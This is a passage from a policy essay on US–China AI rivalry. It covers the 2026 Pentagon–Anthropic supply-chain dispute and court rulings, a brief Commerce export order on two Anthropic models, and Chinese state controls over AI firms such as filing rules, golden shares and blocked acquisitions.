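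Meta argued for open models, which anyone can download and run. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that the world would settle on one open standard and that it ought to be American. In July he said Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

Nvidia used the argument to oppose the controls. In January 2025 it attacked the outgoing Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which would have sorted countries into tiers for buying chips, as a gift to America's competitors. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure that May. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% and that Chinese firms were building their own chips as a result. He also said America would do better if the world's developers, including Chinese ones, worked on American hardware. Amodei accepted at the Council that the controls might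 be stimulating China's chip industry, but he put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and thought the next ten years would decide who dominated AI.

Each company's idea of the national interest matches its commercial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese labs, while Nvidia wants to sell to them. The companies may still be right, since a policy can benefit both a company and the country, but their claims about China need support from sources with no commercial stake.

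The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, goes further and treats OpenAI and Anthropic as drivers of American policy to promote American AI and hold China back. It notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". But the essay itself traces the 2022 controls mainly to Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, and to officials who had come from a Washington research centre. The controls also came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the labs strengthened a policy that the government had already chosen.

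American AI companies haven't always got their way. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had supported, and reopened H20 sales, which Amodei wanted to ban. OpenAI got faster permits and, in December 2025, an order for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois survive. Officials appear to adopt the companies' arguments only when those arguments suit them.

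### Partners of the state, and powers beside it

In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, argued that the labs are both indispensable partners for states and powerful actors in world politics in their own right. He first points to how AI is funded. Public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear power, space flight and the internet, whereas private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and the American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

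Most of the people who can build the strongest models, or who best understand how they fail, work for the labs, so a government may learn late about a breakthrough or a weakness. Segal adds that companies could set technical and safety standards before regulators do, or cut a weaker country off from models and computing power during a dispute over taxes. He concludes that the labs and the American state have not yet found a stable balance. He wants Washington to build strong relations with the companies, but thinks politicising those relations would slow innovation and put foreign customers off American technology.

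The Pentagon's experience in 2026 supports half of this. It replaced Anthropic on most of its classified systems in about seven months, so no single lab proved indispensable. But the replacements were other labs' models, because the Pentagon never had the option of using its own. Even during the ban on Anthropic, the NSA was reportedly using the company's unreleased Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The labs therefore have strong leverage over the government as a group, but each has little alone because its competitors will take the work. They would bargain from a much stronger position if they agreed on common terms for military use, though they would have to consider antitrust law.

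Segal's claim that the labs are powers in their own right is more doubtful. A company that could cut a small country off from its services still needs the American government's permission to export the chips for its overseas data centres, and it depends on American courts to enforce its contracts. It looks powerful from abroad partly because the American government backs it.

### The chip industry as an earlier champion

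American semiconductor companies went through something like this twice. In the early 1960s integrated circuits were expensive and unproven, and the government bought practically all of them for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft's computer. Prices fell as the makers learned from those orders, and by the end of the decade the government's share of the market had fallen to little more than a third.

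By the 1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and American chipmakers argued that the country's defence depended on them. The US government pressed Japan into a trade agreement in 1986. A year later fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a joint research venture, and the Pentagon paid roughly half its budget, about $100 million a year. The American industry recovered in the 1990s, though economists still disagree about how much Sematech contributed. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members cut their own research spending by some $300 million a year, probably because they no longer duplicated one another's work. Government support for national champions therefore does not necessarily make them spend more on the race, particularly if the government pays them to cooperate.

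The lobbying is much the same today, with China in Japan's place, but the market is different. AI labs had hundreds of millions of commercial users before the Pentagon became a serious customer, so the state has much less to offer them than it offered chipmakers in 1962. Its strongest influence now comes from its power to allow or block access to chips, land, export markets and its own networks.

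An AI lab that runs its model in the cloud also keeps a control over its product that the chipmakers of the 1960s lacked. A chipmaker that sold a circuit for a missile had no further say in how the missile flew. The lab still operates its model after the sale, so it can watch for misuse, change what the model refuses to do or withdraw it. The lab can bargain over this control, and a government preparing for war has good reason to want it for itself.

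## What happens when a company refuses its own government?

In 2026 the US government twice used national-security powers against Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars or limits its products in government work, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models after a report that users could bypass their safeguards. The company then switched the models off for everyone.

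### The two limits

Until late 2025 Anthropic got on well with the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had won a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model the military had already installed.

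In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on unsupervised killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael at the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

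The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's AI. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is right, the Pentagon had a fair complaint, because commanders don't want to wait for a software company's permission during a battle.

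Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He took this as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

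### The ban and its revision

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

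In a memo on 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, starting with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied (The Star, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). The memo allowed some exemptions.

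The Pentagon soon narrowed Hegseth's ban to work on defence contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for civilian customers. A second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports. A week before the second memo, a judge in California had blocked the government from enforcing several of its measures but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The new wording may have been an attempt to stay within her order.

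Contractors still had to find and remove Anthropic's products. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to report every use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Finding every use is hard for a firm whose software includes other firms' software, because it may not know which parts rely on Claude. The drone maker General Atomics passed the order on to its own suppliers, and its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), sent in April, still described the products as an unacceptable risk.

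Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could fairly easily give up its Pentagon contract, but the threat of losing other customers put it under the kind of pressure that makes a supplier act as a proxy for its government.

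### Two courts, two answers

The formal designation of 3 March rested on two statutes. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review actions under one of them, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
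| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

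Both laws were aimed at saboteurs, and Lawfare found only one earlier public use of either power. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had broken the 2010 law, denied Anthropic a fair hearing and punished it for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government must then show that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

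Most of Lin's evidence came from the government's own statements. In his four-page memo, the only official justification, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

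In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law's definition depends on what a company does and does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

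Katsas also addressed Anthropic's best technical point, that it has no remote switch for models the military already has. He wrote that the company still shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the government's case. A military that needs regular upgrades depends on the maker's goodwill, and tests may not reveal everything a lab has trained into a model. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests were not enough.

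Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On the majority's reading, she warned, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had backed Anthropic in court, agrees. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling lets the government use a safeguard against foreign spying to coerce its own suppliers.

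The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for favouring AI regulation, which the company had done for years. Lin's answer to a similar argument was that the Pentagon had also tolerated the two limits for two years, and that by its own account it would have feared secret changes to Claude even if Anthropic had signed.

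The appeals court's account explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the president told the housing-finance agency to stop as well, or why Hegseth tried to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin also reviewed those wider orders. Katsas wrote that he did not dispute her reading of the older law.

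Joel Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, and filed a brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical military systems reserving control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic's lawyer answered this objection at the hearing in May by saying that the Pentagon can choose not to buy the model if it dislikes the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That seems right for the Pentagon's own purchases. It is less convincing for contractors, since the Pentagon may well not want Claude inside a weapon that somebody else builds for it.

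On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In mid-November the designation was still in force.

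In June the president ordered national-security agencies, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The memorandum allows narrow waivers, apparently so that the National Security Agency can keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). This is a simpler way for the administration to get what it wanted, because the policy applies to every lab and does not require finding that anyone is a saboteur. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted in the article, cautions that agencies still have to write the policy into each contract.

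### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody at once.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the company needed one to be sure of complying. An online service with customers worldwide does not normally know their nationalities and could not have checked them all in an evening.

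Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed within about a day. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports, from a copy of the letter obtained by Reuters, that Lutnick feared military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to concern cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It called the problem narrow and said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

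#### Is using a model an export?

Under American rules, a company exports controlled technology when it sends the technology abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this much as if the company had sent the design to India. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

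The rule is an awkward fit for a model that runs on its maker's computers. Whether a foreign customer uses Fable in Paris or Chicago, they receive only text, and the model's weights stay on the server. A Harvard Law Review analysis doubts that such access is an export, since the software never leaves the country. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the mere use of a model.

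The government's argument makes sense on security grounds, if not on legal ones. A foreign spy who can get a model to find flaws in an American power grid does not need a copy of the model, so controlling the weights but not the model's answers would miss much of the danger. That does not settle whether Congress gave the Commerce Department power over the answers. The order probably had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who could see the code or weights than for ordinary customers.

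Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends these to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national. The stated worry about Chinese and Russian intelligence would justify shutting out those countries' agents, but it is much harder to see why it required shutting out all other foreigners. Perhaps the department thought that Anthropic could not tell other foreign users from intelligence agents.

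#### How access came back

The department first let Anthropic release the models to selected trusted partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Accounts differ on whether public access to Fable returned that day or on 1 July, perhaps only because the service took time to restore.

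One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June, arguing that no law authorized the order. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, so the withdrawal a week later probably spared the government a ruling on whether using a hosted model is an export. The government could still send a similar letter to another lab.

### The case for a review agency

The government can argue that a serious company had warned it about a powerful hacking tool, and that it had little time and no statute designed for the purpose. If the warning was right, every day of public access might have let somebody break into something important. The order also worked, and the department lifted it in less than three weeks.

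Critics mostly object to how the government decided. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, and outsiders still cannot tell whether anyone independent checked Amazon's finding. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models. The government did not explain why it singled out one lab if others had the same weakness. Because Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "god-complex", some people suspected revenge. This is unproved, and the Commerce Department also had a plausible reason to act.

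The national-security analyst Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the process was bad even if the government was right about the danger. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with several features:

- a standard process for testing claims about dangerous models, which would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and others;
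- new emergency powers written for AI, so that officials could choose a remedy in proportion to the problem;
- safeguards against capture by industry, and enough money to hire competent staff;
- a route for allied countries to recognise each other's reviews.

The obvious objection is that companies would capture such an agency or a president would politicise it. Rasser replies that this has already happened without an agency, because in June one company's unchecked claim decided what another could sell. He is right that a public procedure would make favouritism easier to spot, but it would not protect the agency from political pressure. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. An agency whose head feared dismissal might have followed the procedure in June and still reached the same decision.

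Amodei's proposed aviation-style regulator would have similar powers, and Anthropic still said during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An administration that opposes AI regulation is unlikely to ask Congress to create the agency, and it has less need for one while it can act by sending a letter.

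### Did the rivals gain?

OpenAI announced its own classified deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Four trade associations also filed in support, including CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon. None of the competing labs filed a brief there in its own name.

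Rivals gained the classified work, but Anthropic gained customers elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week after the ban, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, which passed ChatGPT and Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's app store in more than 20 countries. These are the company's own figures, and one week of downloads does not show how many people kept using Claude. Civilian agencies came back too, and a $1-per-user deal for Claude remained open to them until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). When Anthropic went public in November, investors evidently did not think the government had ruined it.

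That outcome might encourage another lab to refuse, but Anthropic had advantages that a smaller company would lack. It had a large commercial business, money for two lawsuits, and a model the government still wanted. Lin's injunction came within four weeks and limited the damage. A start-up that depended on defence contracts could have lost most of its customers in that time.

The June order was harder to resist. Anthropic complied that evening, and no judge had ruled on the order by the time Lutnick withdrew it. Labs replace their best models every few months, so 18 days is a noticeable part of the time a new model has to earn revenue. Courts can overturn an order like this, but they are unlikely to do so quickly enough to prevent that loss.

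Neither action slowed the race much. Both dealt with who could use a finished model, and neither limited how fast Anthropic could train the next one, although a longer ban on its foreign researchers would have hurt. Both also applied to a single company, like fining one firm in the two-firm example and leaving the other free to go fast. The labs had little chance to learn a safety rule from either case. In March the government punished a lab for keeping a limit on dangerous uses, and in June it acted against weak safeguards without publishing a standard that OpenAI or Google could have used to check their own safeguards.

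## How much authority does the Chinese party-state have over its AI companies?

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. A Chinese developer that refused its government could not count on the courts, because the Communist Party leads the judges as well as the ministries. The Party and the government form a single structure, usually called the party-state, which has more ways than Washington to direct a private company. Officials designed most of these ways to control information, money and people. They could use some of them against dangerous AI but have rarely tried.

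### Filing and content rules

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with pornography and harmful falsehoods.

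TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the requirements for the assessment in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it is supposed to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss Chinese politics or history at all.

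Applications built on a model that has already been filed register with a local office instead of filing. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and another 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The regulator can take down a service that skips the filing, and app stores must check that a service has filed before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Companion chatbots that imitate people need a further assessment once they reach a threshold such as one million registered users. Prosecutors criminally charged the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic content its AI generated.

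Chinese regulators have already kept a whole class of AI products from the public until approving them. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first companies received approval. Meanwhile, Baidu and its competitors kept training new models.

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing anything. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that the registry also misses military research, overseas operations and, generally, updates to models already registered. These gaps matter much less for the registry's intended purpose, which was to track AI's effect on public debate and social stability.

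### Party committees, state shares and intelligence work

Chinese company law lets the Party set up an organisation in any company and requires the company to provide the conditions for its activities. Under the Party's constitution, a workplace with three or more full members should have one. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company such as Alibaba, its formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, so it has no formal veto over what the company builds. But it gives officials a source of information inside the firm, and managers know that the same Party controls their licences and loans.

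The state has also bought very small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund under the CAC, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. One director cannot outvote the other two, but can see the company's plans and object early. The best-documented stakes are in businesses that carry news and video, which again suggests that the state's main concern was content.

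Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but an American company can challenge the demand before a judge who does not answer to the agency's political leaders. Chinese companies must keep secret what they learn about intelligence work, so the lack of public cases does not show how often the agencies have used this power on AI developers.

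### Staff, foreign buyers and chips

In May 2026 Chinese agencies began requiring some people in advanced AI work, including staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Academics and managers of state-owned companies had faced similar rules for years. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the extension to private start-ups is new. It is unclear which ranks or jobs it covers. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, thinks incentives keep talent better than restrictions do. If he is right, the policy could slow Chinese labs over time by leading good researchers to stay abroad.

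Manus, which makes AI agents, is the clearest case of the state stopping a firm from leaving. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw it, in an announcement that Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, describes as a single line. The authorities had also barred the co-founders from leaving the country. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under security-review rules that took effect in 2021. By August, Manus had cancelled the sale and was operating independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations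 after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

Manus's Singapore address did not protect it, because its founders were within the Chinese authorities' reach. A national champion can normally leave by giving up the state's help, but Manus could not leave, which makes it much closer to a proxy. China's securities regulator is making it harder for other companies to try to leave. It steers those seeking to list in Hong Kong towards listing as Chinese companies rather than through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

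Officials also steer which chips companies buy, mostly through private instructions. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Washington had just allowed it to sell in China again. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

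This guidance has probably slowed Chinese developers. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips after officials encouraged it to, but ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for the training, which delayed the launch. The government seems willing to accept some delay in developing frontier models in return for independence from American suppliers. Chinese chips have gained market share, as the government wanted. In testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) reports that they took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023.

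### Funds and subsidies

The central government has set up a 60 billion yuan (over $8 billion) AI fund and a venture fund of about $138 billion that has robotics as a key target. Local governments add their own support. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. The Financial Times reported that officials in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Chen Yong, a district official in Shanghai, told Outlook Weekly that his district invests early and tolerates failure.

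State money does not dominate the industry's spending. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and paid for its early models with the fund's profits. A threat to withdraw subsidies would worry a small chip maker much more than it would worry Alibaba.

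### Ant Group and the crackdown of 2020 and 2021

The party-state has shown its power over large private technology companies. Ant Group, the payments and lending company Jack Ma spun out of Alibaba, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have been a world record for a stock market listing. On 24 October, Ma publicly accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

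The suspension was partly a punishment, but the regulators also had a reasonable case. Ant arranged a huge volume of consumer loans and left banks to carry almost all the risk. A draft rule published the day regulators summoned Ma would have made lenders like Ant fund at least 30% of such loans themselves.

The government took wider action in 2021. In April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June against the CAC's wishes. Within five days, the CAC had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Later in July, the government banned companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

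No American agency could have done all this so quickly. A single order can be just as fast in the United States, where the Commerce Department made Anthropic close two models in one evening. But that order applied to one company and lasted 18 days, while the tutoring ban covered the whole industry and no court was going to suspend it.

The crackdown targeted online lending, shopping platforms, tutoring and video games, which officials thought caused debt, inequality or distraction. During the same years, they increased support for chips and other technology they considered strategic. As growth slowed, the campaign ended and officials began to praise private companies again. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited both Ma and Liang to a meeting with business leaders. The crackdown shows that the state can halt an industry, but it is poor evidence that the state would halt one it considers a source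 of national power.

### Fierce competition and different officials

Even with these powers, Chinese officials don't run the labs. *China's AI Landscape* is subtitled "a free-for-all, not a central plan". In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at a very low price, and within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu had made two of its own free. A planner would have had little reason to order a price war that hurt all three companies. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now face pressure from shareholders too.

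A company that is behind can benefit commercially from publishing open-weight models, which attract developers who would not trust a Chinese cloud service and undercut American companies that charge for access. Publishing them also weakens the state's control. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version with the political censorship trained out of it, and Chinese regulators could not stop it. They would be equally powerless if a published model turned out to be dangerous.

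Officials also disagree with one another. The CAC's filing process could slow companies down, but the Beijing city government has helped them through it. The city introduced one-to-one guidance that cut the average filing time from four months to two (GMT8 Press, 2026). It also advertises its share of the country's registered models, about 30%, as an achievement (Beijing municipal government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). An official whose success depends on that share has little reason to find problems with a model.

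The central government sometimes restrains the provinces. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the five-year plan that began in 2026 lets the central government control where data centres are built. The purpose is to cut waste, but the government would also know where the large data centres are, which would help it enforce a limit on training if it ever set one.

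### Several AI races

American politicians often assume that China is trying to reach AGI first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, disputed this in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, and set out the argument more fully in his testimony in April. He thinks that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that Chinese companies therefore compete in several other ways:

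- **Efficiency.** Developers get more from fewer chips. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only part of itself for each piece of text, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory.
- **Adoption.** Cheap open-weight models spread widely. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
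- **Physical integration.** China's strength in manufacturing helps it put AI into cars, phones and robots. One company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

The state is also trying to build an entire chip industry that does not need foreign suppliers, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project.

Official documents fit his account fairly well. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for use, including 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027, but none for reaching AGI. Osaji argues similarly that China expects power to come more from worldwide use of its systems than from having the best model. If they are right, many American claims that a slowdown would hand China the decisive prize concern a prize the Chinese government is not focused on.

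The argument has two weaknesses. First, the companies are more ambitious than the ministries. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Second, Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital. America's four biggest data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which no Chinese company could match. Chinese companies may compete with them directly once they have the money. China's drive for chips makes this more likely, since a country that only wanted AI in its factories would need fewer of the most advanced ones.

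The government also takes pride in frontier models. On 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman praised DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, for releasing models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He also promised faster work on an AI law at the press conference, the technology site IT之家 reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

### What Chinese safety policy covers

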